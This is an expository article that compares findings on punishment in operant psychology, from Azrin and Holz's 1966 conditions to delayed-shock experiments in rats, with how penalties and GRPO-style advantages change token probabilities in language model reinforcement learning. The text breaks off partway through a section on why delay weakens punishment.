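# When punishment suppresses behavior: the conditions found since Azrin and Holz, and their counterparts in language model training

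## What punishment means in operant research, and the 1966 review

Operant psychology studies how the consequences of an action change how often it recurs. Punishment is a consequence that makes the response it follows less frequent. The response might be a rat's press on a lever or a pigeon's peck at a lit disc. The consequence is usually a brief electric shock, but it can be a loud noise or a loss of points. How much the response declines depends heavily on how the punishment is arranged. In 1966 Nathan Azrin and William Holz, of Anna State Hospital in Illinois, reviewed the laboratory research in a book chapter titled "Punishment" and drew from it a list of conditions under which punishment suppresses behavior most. Later researchers have tested and extended the list, and found cases where it fails. The list has recently drawn interest for language model training too, where developers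 lower the score of outputs they do not want, but it is unclear how many of the same conditions matter there.

### The experiment

In an operant experiment on punishment, a hungry animal first learns that a response produces food, and the experimenter keeps providing food until the animal responds at a steady rate. The experimenter then adds a punisher, such as electric shock, while the response continues to produce food on the same schedule. Since nothing else changes, a fall in the response rate suggests that the punisher caused it. If the rate had still been climbing when the shocks began, the experimenter couldn't tell how much of the later change came from the shocks and how much from learning, hunger or fatigue.

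A steady response rate requires a suitable schedule, the rule that determines which responses are rewarded. On a variable-interval schedule of 30 seconds (VI 30 s), a food pellet becomes available after an unpredictable wait that averages 30 seconds, and the next press collects it. The animal cannot tell when the wait is over, so it presses at a moderate, even pace. It also gets nearly as much food when it presses more slowly. A rat that presses at random moments 20 times a minute collects a pellet about every 33 seconds, and at 10 presses a minute it still collects one about every 36 seconds. On a fixed-ratio schedule, which rewards every nth press, halving the rate of pressing would halve the food.

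Researchers usually report suppression by giving the response rate under punishment as a percentage of the rate before punishment. Some instead use a suppression ratio, which is the rate under punishment divided by the sum of the two rates. If a rat goes from 20 presses a minute to 5, it is responding at 25% of its baseline, and its suppression ratio is 5/(5 + 20), or 0.2. A ratio of 0.5 means no change, and 0 means that the response has stopped.

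Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Tran and colleagues (2021) used the whole design in *Instrumental aversion coding in the basolateral amygdala*. They gave eight hungry male rats two levers, one at a time, alternating every five minutes for 40 minutes a day. Both levers delivered pellets on the VI 30 s schedule, and after seven days the rats pressed them about equally. For the next six days, every tenth press on one of the levers also produced a half-second shock of 0.4 milliamperes (mA) to the feet, whether or not that press earned a pellet. The punished lever was on the left for some rats and on the right for others, so that a side preference could not be mistaken for an effect of the shock.

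Presses on the punished lever dropped and then recovered modestly over the later sessions, while presses on the other lever rose. The rats also took longer to start pressing when the punished lever was presented. In a final ten-minute test, the experimenters presented both levers, switched off the shock and reinforced presses on either lever from one shared schedule, so that neither lever offered more reinforcement. The rats still preferred the lever that had never produced a shock.

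### Defining punishment by its effect

Under Azrin and Holz's definition, a stimulus punishes a response if delivering it after the response makes that response less likely in the future. According to Duarte's thesis on the history of the concept, the definition in their chapter also requires that the stimulus follow the response immediately, which makes one of the conditions for effective punishment part of the definition.

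An event is a punisher if it makes the behavior it follows less frequent, whether or not it hurts or anyone intends it to punish. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, a discussion of applied behavior analysis (the use of operant methods in treatment, above all with autistic people), gives the example of a driver who parks across two spaces and hears a passerby call it inconsiderate. If the driver does it less often afterwards, the remark was a punisher. A shock that an animal can feel but that doesn't change its rate of responding is not a punisher, as Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018) point out in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*. In *Shocking action*, Eder et al. (2017) found that making a shock depend on a person's action was not enough to suppress the action, and that expecting the shock could even make people start the action faster.

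B. F. Skinner, the founder of operant research, had already defined punishment as a procedure. In a 1953 passage on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 12* page, he describes it as withdrawing a positive reinforcer or presenting a negative one, and leaves its effect to be determined by experiment. Colombo dos Santos and Carvalho Neto connect the two definitions to a disagreement over whether punishment is the mirror image of reinforcement, as Azrin and Holz held and Skinner did not.

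Church (1963), in *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*, had considered defining punishment by the suppression of behavior. He saw no logical objection to this definition but rejected it because he thought the effects of punishment were too unreliable. He noted that most theorists preferred to call a stimulus aversive if an animal would learn to escape it. Solomon's *Punishment*, a 1963 lecture published in 1964, also used escape and avoidance. Church saw a weakness in that approach too, because hardly any experimenters checked whether their animals would learn to escape the shock, and some used shocks of under a tenth of a second, too brief for a pigeon to escape.

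A drawback of the 1966 definition is that it makes "punishment suppresses behavior" true by definition. But it leaves the useful empirical question of which events suppress which responses, and under what arrangement. It also lets researchers ask whether a penalty made a language model's output rarer without first settling whether the model can feel anything.

### Punishment, extinction, avoidance and fear

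Several other procedures also change how often an animal responds, and in a careless experiment they are easy to confuse with punishment.

In extinction, a response declines because it no longer produces a reward. Under punishment, the response still produces the reward but also produces an aversive event. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* treats this difference as basic. The two procedures are harder to tell apart when the punisher is a loss. A person who loses points for each button press is undergoing punishment, because the loss depends on pressing, whereas a person whose presses merely stop earning points is undergoing extinction.

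Punishment and avoidance differ in how responding changes the probability of a shock. Let p(*O* | *R*) be the probability of a shock when the animal responds, and p(*O* | no *R*) the probability when it does not. If the first is higher, the arrangement can punish the response. If it is lower, the arrangement is avoidance, and the response should become more frequent. If the two are equal, responding does not change the chance of a shock, but the animal can still learn that a certain place or signal goes with shock, which is Pavlovian fear conditioning.

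Fear causes the most trouble, because a frightened rat freezes and stops pressing the lever. A drop in pressing therefore does not show by itself that the rat has learned anything about the consequences of pressing. Researchers took this doubt seriously in the 1950s, after William Estes reported in 1944 that shocks unrelated to pressing suppressed it about as much as shocks given for pressing.

One remedy is to compare the two kinds of shock directly. Church describes an experiment that Hunt and Brady published in 1955. Their rats pressed a lever for food on a variable-interval schedule, with an occasional three-minute signal. In one group, every press during the signal produced a 1.5 mA shock. The other group received two such shocks at the end of the signal, whatever the rats did. Both groups almost stopped pressing during the signal, so those presses alone would not have shown a difference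 between them. Their other behavior differed a great deal. Rats in the second group crouched, froze and defecated, pressed less even on days without the signal, and took much longer to resume pressing once the shocks had ended. Rats in the first group mostly started toward the lever and then stopped.

Azrin made a similar comparison with pigeons in 1956, and this time the response rate did differ. While an orange light was on, the shock came either at the end of a fixed or variable delay or at the first peck after the delay ended. The birds pecked far less when the shock depended on a peck. Contingent shock can also suppress behavior at lower intensities. Church cites a 1961 finding by Annau and Kamin that 0.28 mA was too weak to produce suppression through conditioned fear but strong enough to punish.

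These studies had not equalized the number of shocks in the two conditions. The obvious remedy is to give each rat whose presses produce shocks a partner that receives the same shocks at the same moments, regardless of what the partner is doing. Church worked out that this design is biased because rats differ in sensitivity. If the partner is more sensitive, it stops pressing first, and the other rat presses a few more times, receives a few more shocks and stops too. If the partner is less sensitive, the first rat stops almost at once, no more shocks come for either, and the partner goes on pressing indefinitely. Averaged over many pairs, the partners will press more, even if the timing of the shock makes no difference.

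Brown and Kent (1965), in *Sequential Effects of Contingent and Non-Contingent Punishment*, used a control of roughly this kind. Over 19 one-hour sessions on a VI 60 s schedule, half the rats received a shock for every press, and the other half received shocks uncorrelated with pressing. Both groups slowed down, but the first slowed much more and did not recover, while the second partly recovered. By Church's argument, part of this difference could be an artifact, though the bias he described is greatest when a few shocks permanently stop an animal from responding.

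An unpunished second lever avoids the pairing problem because each rat serves as its own control, so sensitivity and shock history are the same whichever lever it presses. General fear should reduce pressing on both levers, while learning the consequence of one response should reduce only that response. In their 2018 review, Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues add that suppression of the unpunished lever occurs together with freezing, and that fear contributes most in the early sessions and fades as punishment training continues.

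The 2021 experiment does well on this test. Pressing on the safe lever rose while pressing on the punished lever fell, and video showed the rats spending little time immobile. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues used only males because female rats tend to show a broader, fear-like suppression in this task, so the effect may not be as specific in every group of animals. During punishment the rats also tended to stay near the safe lever's position whichever lever was extended, so they may have come to dislike a place rather than the pressing itself. Some experimenters deal with this ambiguity by punishing one of two movements on the same object, such as pushing a bar to the left but not to the right.

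The two-response design also works with people and without shock. *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* used a computer game in which one response sometimes produced a spaceship whose attack took 20% of the player's total points, and the other produced a harmless ship. Over three blocks, the participants as a group came to prefer the safe response.

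### From Thorndike's doubts to the 1966 chapter

For much of the period before 1966, prominent psychologists doubted that punishment had any lasting direct effect. In 1913, Edward Thorndike wrote that a satisfying outcome strengthens the connection between a situation and a response and that an annoying one weakens it. By 1932 he had given up the second claim. He reported that reward always strengthened a connection substantially, but punishment "weakened it little or not at all."

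Skinner came to a similar view from a 1938 experiment in which a lever slapped the rat's paw. According to Solomon, the rats pressed more slowly for a while, then faster than usual, and made as many presses in total before giving up as rats that weren't slapped. Skinner concluded that suppression was temporary and indirect. In a passage on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12* page, he attributes it to an emotional reaction that the lever comes to arouse. His novel *Walden Two* (1948) describes a community that does without punishment. The experiment was a narrow basis for his view, because the slap was brief and came during extinction, when pressing no longer produced food. It therefore didn't test how punishment affects a response that is still being rewarded.

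Church collected evidence on both sides. Experiments on choice counted against Thorndike's later view. In one that Muenzinger published in 1934, rats learned which of two cards led to food. Rats that received a weak shock for wrong choices made an average of 10.8 errors in 100 trials, compared with 30.0 for rats that received none. But Church also found cases in which shocks seemed to strengthen the response they followed. In one study, dogs learned to jump a barrier to avoid a shock, and the experimenters then reversed the rule so that jumping produced the shock. Most of the dogs kept jumping through 100 such trials, and those that did jumped faster and more vigorously than before. By the 1966 definition, the shock was not a punisher of jumping for those dogs.

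Church's explanation was that a shock can restore the conditions under which the animal first learned the response. He cited an experiment by Carlsmith in which rats learned to run from either a shock or a loud horn. The rats then kept running longest if running was followed by the same stimulus they had learned to avoid. From the whole literature, Church concluded only that a shock for responding has varied effects compared with no shock, but suppresses responding more, or at least facilitates it less, than the same shock tied only to a signal. He admitted that few of the experiments showing facilitation had included the comparison needed to test this.

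Solomon was blunter, calling the scientific basis of Skinner's conclusions "shabby" and listing the belief that punishment is ineffective among the field's "unscientific legends." He said that as a shock was raised from about 0.1 to 4 mA, its effect could go from almost none, through temporary and then partial suppression, to complete suppression with no observable recovery. It was therefore unsurprising that laboratories using different intensities disagreed. He also observed that most experiments reporting only temporary effects had given the animal no way to get food except by making the punished response.

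Solomon had already described several of the conditions now associated with Azrin and Holz in his lecture, including punishing close in time to the response, introducing punishment suddenly rather than gradually, and providing a rewarded alternative. In their 1966 chapter, Azrin and Holz went further by treating such conditions systematically, within a single kind of experiment and with response rate as the common measure. Much of the evidence came from their own work with pigeons.

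### The conditions for maximum suppression

As later authors reproduce it, the chapter's list has fourteen points. Some of them belong together, and in paraphrase they come to this:

- Leave the animal no way to escape or dodge the punisher.
- Make the punisher as intense as possible, and start at full intensity instead of building up to it.
- Deliver it immediately after the response, and ideally after every response.
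- Avoid long periods of punishment, especially with a mild punisher, because the response may recover while punishment is still in force.
- Do not let the punisher become a sign that reinforcement is on its way. Let it signal that reinforcement has stopped.
- Reduce the animal's motivation to make the response, and reduce how often the response pays.
- Provide an alternative response that earns at least as much without punishment. Failing that, give the animal access to another situation where it can get the same reinforcement unpunished.
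- Where the punisher itself is impractical, use a stimulus that has been paired with it, or take away reinforcement.

The point about escape comes from laboratory practice. A rat on an electrified floor can change how much current it receives by moving, so Azrin shocked his pigeons through implanted electrodes, which let him control the dose. Other entries have little to do with the punisher. The same shock can suppress behavior less when the animal is hungrier, the response earns more reinforcement, or the animal has no alternative response.

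The list describes how to suppress a response as much as possible, without limiting the harm done in the process. According to later accounts, the chapter also warns about side effects. Punishment may drive the subject away from the person who delivers it, provoke aggression toward that person or bystanders, and arouse emotional behavior that interferes with desirable behavior. According to one of these accounts, the side effects should grow with the intensity of the punisher, so a mild punisher combined with a reinforced alternative would be better in practice, even though the list includes maximum intensity.

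### Whose behavior, and at what cost

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments that used electric shock on pigeons and rats. Church noted that experimenters favored shock because it is easy to measure and control, and he could only hope that results with animals would apply to children. Duarte surveyed punishment papers in the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior* and found that their number declined over time as the use of shock fell, while human subjects became more common in the last years covered. Most of the papers did not define punishment.

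Evidence that a procedure suppresses behavior, such as a steep suppression curve from a pigeon, does not establish that anyone should use it. Some autism rights activists regard punishment in behavioral treatment as inhumane, especially the shock devices at the Judge Rotenberg Center, a residential facility in Massachusetts. The practice still has defenders. *Contingent Electric Skin Shock*, a 2023 commentary, argues that no study cited in favor of milder methods compared them directly with skin shock or treated equally severe behavior. Even if that is right, the absence of such studies cannot establish that shock is acceptable.

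In *On the Status of Knowledge for Using Punishment* (2002), Dorothea Lerman and Christina Vorndran reviewed basic research on the factors in Azrin and Holz's list alongside clinical studies of people with behavior disorders, to see how far the laboratory findings could guide treatment. They concluded that punishment was not yet understood well enough to support a systematic and effective technology of treatment. They called in particular for research on how to make less intrusive punishers work better and how to withdraw punishment without losing its effects.

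## How a penalty changes a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Software then draws a token at random from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The logits depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To make an output less frequent, a developer has to change the weights so that the tokens in it become less probable.

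Developers do much of this with reinforcement learning, which comes late in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the model has by then learned to continue ordinary text and practiced on example answers, so it can already respond to questions. Reinforcement learning mostly changes which of its possible answers it gives most often.

### The training loop

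Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, break the procedure into its parts. With small variations, the loop runs like this:

1. The model generates several outputs for each prompt in a batch, often eight or sixteen.
2. A grader gives each output a score. The grader may be a program that checks a math answer, a set of software tests, or another model that predicts human ratings.
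3. The training algorithm turns each score into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the output did than some baseline, typically the average for that prompt.
4. The algorithm changes the weights slightly, raising the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of those with a negative one. The changed model then generates the next batch.

The update rule follows from the goal of raising the average score. If the model produces output *y* with probability *p*(*y*), and the grader gives it the score *r*(*y*), the average score is *J* = Σ *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*). Writing ∇ for the rate of change with respect to the weights, and using the identity ∇*p* = *p* ∇log *p*,

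∇*J* = Σ *r*(*y*) ∇*p*(*y*) = Σ *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*).

The last expression is an average over the model's own outputs, so the algorithm can estimate it from a sample. For each sampled output, the algorithm finds the change in the weights that would make that output more probable, multiplies the change by the output's score, and applies the result.

Subtracting the same baseline *b* from every score leaves this average unchanged. The subtracted part, *b* Σ ∇*p*(*y*), is 0 because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes cancel. Almost every algorithm subtracts a baseline because it makes the estimate less noisy.

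Whether a score acts as a penalty depends on the average score of the outputs for the same prompt. The update makes an output that scored 0.6 less likely if the average is 0.8, and it makes an output that scored −3 more likely if the average is −5. Even a correct answer can score below the average, as *GDEPO* (2026) proves for graders that add several scores. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and good style earns up to 1 more. If three correct answers score 1.9, 1.9 and 1.1 and a wrong one scores 0.5, the average is 1.35, so the correct answer that scored 1.1 becomes less likely.

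### What one penalty does to the next token

Suppose that at some position the model gives token A a probability of 0.6, token B 0.3 and token C 0.1. It produces A, and the output containing A gets an advantage of −1. For the softmax, the derivative of log *p*(A) is 1 − *p*(A) with respect to A's logit, −*p*(B) with respect to B's and −*p*(C) with respect to C's. Multiplying by the advantage flips the signs, so with a step size of 1, A's logit changes by −0.4, B's by +0.3 and C's by +0.1.

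Adding a number to a logit multiplies the token's probability by the exponential of that number, before rescaling:

| Token | Old probability | Logit change | Before rescaling | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (penalized) | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.402 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.3 | 0.405 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.111 | 0.12 |

A's probability fell by about 0.16, and B gained 0.14 of that. B had been three times as likely as C, but it gained about seven times as much. The penalty contained no information about B, which gained only because the model already gave it a high probability. If B is also wrong, it will keep its gain until the model produces B and the grader penalizes it.

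Penalizing an unlikely token can also make an unpenalized token less likely. If the model produces C and the output gets the same advantage of −1, the logits change by +0.6 for A, +0.3 for B and −0.9 for C, and the new probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. A gains all the probability that B and C lose, even though only C was penalized. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it gets worse the less likely the penalized output was. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole outputs.

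These calculations assume the algorithm can set the logits directly. In a real model, it changes weights shared by every position and prompt, so a penalty in one place also shifts probabilities elsewhere. The pattern still appears in practice. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) varied the weight of penalties on different tokens in wrong answers. Heavier penalties on the most probable tokens kept the model's choices more varied, while heavier penalties on the least probable tokens made them narrower.

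### Penalties within a group of outputs

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, computes the advantage by comparing an output with the others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose the model produces eight outputs and the grader takes 1 point from each of two, so two score −1 and six score 0. The mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The penalized outputs get an advantage of −0.75/0.433 = −1.73, and the other six get 0.25/0.433 = +0.58. If the grader takes 10 points instead, the mean and standard deviation become ten times as large, and the advantages stay the same.

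The exact values depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. The figures above follow *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the summed squared deviations by the number of outputs. Some software divides by one less than that number, which gives −1.62 and +0.54, but the size of the penalty still cancels.

The number of outputs the grader penalizes does matter. If it penalizes a share *f* of the group, each penalized output gets −√((1 − *f*)/*f*) and each of the others gets √(*f*/(1 − *f*)). If one output in eight is penalized, it gets −2.65, but if seven are penalized, each gets only −0.38. So training pushes harder against each remaining instance as the behavior becomes rarer, even if the penalty stays the same. This holds when the scores differ only by the penalty. If the outputs also differ in correctness, a larger penalty counts for more relative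 to the points for correctness, so developers still have to choose its size.

If all eight outputs incur the same penalty, each penalty equals the group's mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Brown and Kent's rats, by contrast, slowed down most when every press produced a shock. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes the problem of identical scores in training a model to find mistakes in failed attempts at a task. An output's main score was 0 unless it caught at least one real mistake, so a group in which no output caught one provided no gradient. The remedy was to give part of the score for correctly judging whether the attempt had failed at all, which restored some differences within the group.

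The comparison can also penalize correct answers when the grader is wrong. *TRUER* (2026) discusses training without an answer key, where the most common answer counts as correct. In its example, 18 of 32 outputs share a wrong answer, 10 are right and 4 are wrong in other ways. By the formula above, each of the 18 gets +0.88, while each of the 10 correct answers gets −1.13. Many rounds of such updates can make the correct answer too rare to recover.

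### Training on wrong answers alone

Group normalization always pairs its penalties with boosts, so an ordinary GRPO run cannot show what the penalties do by themselves. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two. (Their "negative reinforcement" means penalizing wrong answers. In operant psychology the term means strengthening a response by removing something unpleasant.)

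They trained two Qwen models on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The models generated eight answers per problem, and each answer scored +1 if correct and −1 if wrong. One version of each model learned only from its wrong answers and another only from its correct ones. For comparison, they trained other versions on both kinds of answer, using GRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that estimates the baseline with a separate model.

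Their measure was Pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Pass@1 reflects how reliable a single answer is. Pass@256 shows whether the model can reach a correct answer at all, given many tries. To reduce noise, they generated *n* answers per problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and computed the chance that a random selection of *k* would include at least one, which is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. These are their results in percent for the larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the MATH test problems and on AIME 2025, a harder competition:

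| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

On MATH, training with penalties alone improved single-attempt accuracy (Pass@1) nearly as much as GRPO and PPO did, without lowering the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Training on correct answers alone also raised Pass@1, but made the model less likely to find a solution in many attempts. The AIME lead of 53.3% over 46.7% is less dramatic than it looks, because the competition has only 30 problems and the gap is two problems.

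The other model, Qwen3-4B, can answer either directly or after a long stretch of written reasoning. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it in the direct mode. Its Pass@1 on MATH reached 94.0 after training on wrong answers alone and 93.9 after GRPO, a difference too small to rank the two methods. The untrained model already scored 94.5 in its reasoning mode, so the penalties made an existing ability available in the model's direct answers. Training only on correct answers failed to do this.

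Their explanation uses the token calculation above, except that they differentiate the probability rather than its logarithm. This multiplies each logit change by the penalized token's probability but leaves the directions and proportions the same. A wrong answer contains many correct tokens, such as those that follow ordinary grammar, and the model usually gives these a probability close to 1. The penalty on such a token is proportional to 1 − *p*, so its probability barely changes. Where the model was less certain, the lost probability goes to alternatives that were already fairly likely, and in a well-trained model many of those are right. Once the model stops making a given mistake, the penalties for it stop as well. On this account, penalties refine what the model has already learned and add little that is new.

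If that account is right, penalties alone should work badly when the likely alternatives are poor. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment on three models. Penalties alone helped a math-trained Qwen model much like the one Zhu and colleagues had used, though less than training on both kinds of answer did. They harmed a model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one. Scores for Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model without specialized math training, fluctuated without lasting progress, and the model eventually produced garbled characters. Tang and colleagues attribute this to penalties that kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones took their place.

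Studies disagree about what penalties do when training also includes rewards. Zhu and colleagues argue that their analysis also applies to PPO and GRPO, because the extra features of those algorithms rescale or limit the updates without reversing them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested whether the effects of single updates add up over a whole run. They calculated whether the penalties at earlier stages of training had moved the model toward or away from the answers it gave once fully trained. When training used only penalties, the penalties moved the model steadily toward those answers. In PPO and GRPO, the rewards moved it toward them and the penalties mostly moved it away.

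Wang and colleagues think that the penalties in PPO and GRPO keep the model trying alternatives. Their measurements are consistent with this but don't establish it, since an update that leads away from the final answers may not lead to anything useful. But the result limits what one can conclude from Zhu and colleagues' experiment, because a penalty that can improve a model by itself may still play a different part in ordinary training.

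### Which penalized outputs teach most

Zhu and colleagues gave every wrong answer the same −1, even when all eight answers to a problem were wrong. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that such groups of answers are a poor source of penalties, because a penalty makes an answer less likely without specifying which answers should become more likely. If none of the model's answers is acceptable, the probability may move to other wrong answers.

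Xu and colleagues worked on tasks where failing a check proves an answer wrong but passing doesn't prove it right, as with a short list of software tests. Their method penalizes only the answers that fail, and multiplies each penalty by the share of the group of answers that passed, so a group with no passing answers gets no penalty. The penalty also fades once an answer has become much less likely than it was under the original model. In a comparison on programming problems, this weighting beat both plain negative-only training and a version with the fading but without the weighting.

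On the programming benchmark CodeContests, their model solved 67.0% of the problems when given 512 attempts at each, compared with 51.1% for the base model and 48.5% for a model trained with GRPO. On the first attempt, the GRPO model did better, solving 37.2% to their model's 26.9%. Penalties preserved the range of solutions the model could find, but did much less to make its first attempt correct.

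The effect of a penalty may also depend on how plausible the wrong answer is. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a separate model to write solutions that look sound but end in a wrong answer. They then paired these with correct solutions and trained models that had already been through reinforcement learning to prefer the correct ones. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improved by an average of 2.03% over seven benchmarks. Of the kinds of wrong answer they compared, only training with the plausible ones beat reinforcement learning alone on all three models tested. Because each pair also contained a correct solution, the gain does not show what the penalty does on its own.

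Within a wrong answer, some tokens deserve the penalty more than others. *Cliff* (2026) has a second model locate the first mistake, then penalizes only what follows and gives credit to the valid steps before it. *TTPO* (2026) restricts the penalty to half of the tokens, mainly the improbable ones at points where the model was otherwise confident, on the theory that these are the most likely errors. The mistakes may well be there, but penalizing improbable tokens also narrows what the model will try next, through the squeezing effect. To keep the model's choices varied, Tang and colleagues instead put extra weight on the most probable tokens in wrong answers, but they had to phase it out because training collapsed if it lasted too long.

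### How this differs from punishing an animal

A rat feels a shock, and the rat's own learning then changes how often it presses the lever. In the loop above, nothing aversive happens to the model between the score and the change in behavior. The algorithm uses the score to calculate new weights, and the model normally doesn't receive the score as input. A penalty can still count as punishment in Azrin and Holz's sense if it makes the behavior rarer.

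The direct calculation also makes a penalty's immediate effect more predictable than a shock's. A sufficiently small update against a single output always makes that output less likely, whereas Church described dogs that jumped faster when jumping produced a shock. The effect of a whole batch is less certain, because the updates for thousands of other outputs change the same weights.

Language models also have no obvious counterpart to the fear that a rat learns from shocks unrelated to its behavior. The nearest equivalent of such shocks in training is a random score, which penalizes whichever outputs happen to score below average. Clay and colleagues report that random scores on a broad mix of prompts made a model's choices more random and its performance worse. On a narrow set of math prompts, random scores could improve performance if the model already tended to get the answers right.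 The damage on broad prompts was unselective, like fear, but it came from reinforcing arbitrary outputs and didn't require an emotional state.

A model has no hunger, so developers cannot reduce its motivation as Azrin and Holz advised. In training, a model's tendency toward a behavior depends on how probable the behavior already is and on any points the grader awards for it, including points the model could earn instead through an unpenalized alternative.

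A rat keeps learning for as long as it has access to the lever, whereas a language model's weights normally change only during training. A user's complaint after release may therefore affect the rest of that conversation, but it does not change the weights.

Finally, reinforcement learning can penalize a behavior only when the model produces it and the grader detects it. Experimenters can likewise punish only the presses a rat makes, but they first train the rat to press steadily. A behavior that developers want to remove from a model may be rare. If it occurs in 1% of outputs, only about 8% of groups of eight outputs will contain an example, and if it occurs in one in 10,000, fewer than one group in a thousand will.

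Clay and colleagues measured the same limit with rewards. They rewarded models only for producing a particular movie quote. A model that already produced the quote about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A model that started at about 0.5% never learned to produce it reliably.

Developers can get around the limit by penalizing text from another source. Such text is often unlikely for the model to begin with, and the squeezing effect is strongest on unlikely text. Clay and colleagues used this approach when they trained some models directly against the quote until its probability was close to zero. Rewarding the quote afterwards did not bring it back, because the models never produced it and so never received the reward.

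## Delay between the behavior and its punishment

Azrin and Holz advised experimenters to deliver a punisher immediately after the response. Moffitt (1982) quotes their evidence in *Relevance to Delinquency/Deterrence of the Learning Theory Model of Punishment*. During the first hour, immediate punishment was no more effective than non-immediate. After that, responding stayed low under immediate punishment but recovered substantially, and often completely, under non-immediate punishment.

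They appear to be describing Azrin's 1956 experiment with pigeons, which Solomon also cites as evidence that delay weakens punishment. But its comparison shocks were both delayed and unrelated to pecking. To isolate the effect of delay, an experimenter has to make every shock depend on a response and vary only the time between the two.

### Delayed shock in rats

Camp, Raymond and Church (1967) varied the delay between a behavior and its punishment in rats and found less suppression at longer delays. Moffitt cites a 1969 review by Church, which concluded that most of this loss of suppression occurs within about the first five seconds of delay.

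Cohen (1968), in *Punishment: The Interactive Effects of Delay and Intensity of Shock*, varied the strength of the shock as well as its delay. Rats pressed a lever for food on separate trials, and the shock followed a press after 0, 7, 14 or 28 seconds. When the shock was immediate, about 0.20 mA was enough to make presses substantially fewer and slower. At the three longer delays it took about 0.50 mA or more, so a stronger shock could make up for the delay.

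The stronger shock may have worked differently, however. Cohen related the result to Annau and Kamin's experiment, in which a shock had to reach 0.49 mA to suppress pressing through conditioned fear. If a delayed shock suppresses pressing only at intensities that also produce fear, some of the suppression may come from fear of the whole situation rather than from learning that pressing leads to shock. That would help explain why delays of 7 and 28 seconds required about the same current. Cohen's figures fit this explanation, but confirming it would require a comparison with an unpunished second lever.

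In *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior* (Solinas, Lardeux and colleagues, 2024), each of 48 rats could limit its shocks by pressing less. Every press produced a sugar pellet, and every press after the first two also produced a 0.45 mA shock. The shock grew longer with every two presses, from 0.05 to 0.71 seconds, and the sequence started over if the rat stopped pressing for five minutes. The rats made about 22 presses per session when the shock was immediate, about 48 when it was delayed by 6 seconds, and about 51 when it was delayed by 12 seconds. A 3-second delay had no significant effect on the group as a whole.

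The total electric charge the rats accepted rose more than eightfold, from 0.97 to 8.17 millicoulombs. This increase exaggerates the effect of delay, because each successive press brought a longer shock. The number of presses slightly more than doubled, and is probably a better measure of the effect.

Individual rats also varied widely around the group average. Solinas and colleagues divided the animals by how much immediate shock they had tolerated. The more resistant half accepted more shock at a delay of 3 seconds, but the more sensitive half did so only at 12 seconds. The two halves did not differ in sensitivity to pain.

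Liley, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Sex Differences and Effects of Predictive Cues on Delayed Punishment Discounting*, gave ten male and ten female rats a choice. One lever produced one food pellet, and the other produced three pellets and a mild shock of 0.35 mA. During each session the delay before the shock rose in steps from 0 to 16 seconds, and in a final block there was no shock. These are the percentages of choices that went to the larger, punished reward:

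| Delay before shock | Males | Females |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 17.6 | 8.7 |
| 4 s | 28.9 | 23.7 |
| 8 s | 42.9 | 32.7 |
| 12 s | 60.7 | 36.1 |
| 16 s | 78.5 | 41.5 |
| No shock | 82.8 | 45.0 |

With a 16-second delay, both sexes chose the larger reward nearly as often as they did without any shock. Liley and colleagues conclude that females discount delayed punishment less than males. But the sexes differed just as much in the final block, and three females avoided the larger reward even then, so the females may have been slower to return to a lever that had produced shocks. The delays also always came in the same rising order, so time spent in the session may have affected the rats' choices. Solinas and colleagues tested two groups of rats with different orders and found no significant difference between the groups.

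### Why delay weakens punishment

Delay may weaken punishment because the animal does other things during the wait, and the punisher then follows those more closely than it follows the response. Moffitt gives the example of a boy who steals a car, enjoys the drive, takes a busy street where the police stop him, cooperates with the officer and is later fined. If only timing mattered, the fine should make him less likely to cooperate or to take a busy street the next time he steals a car.

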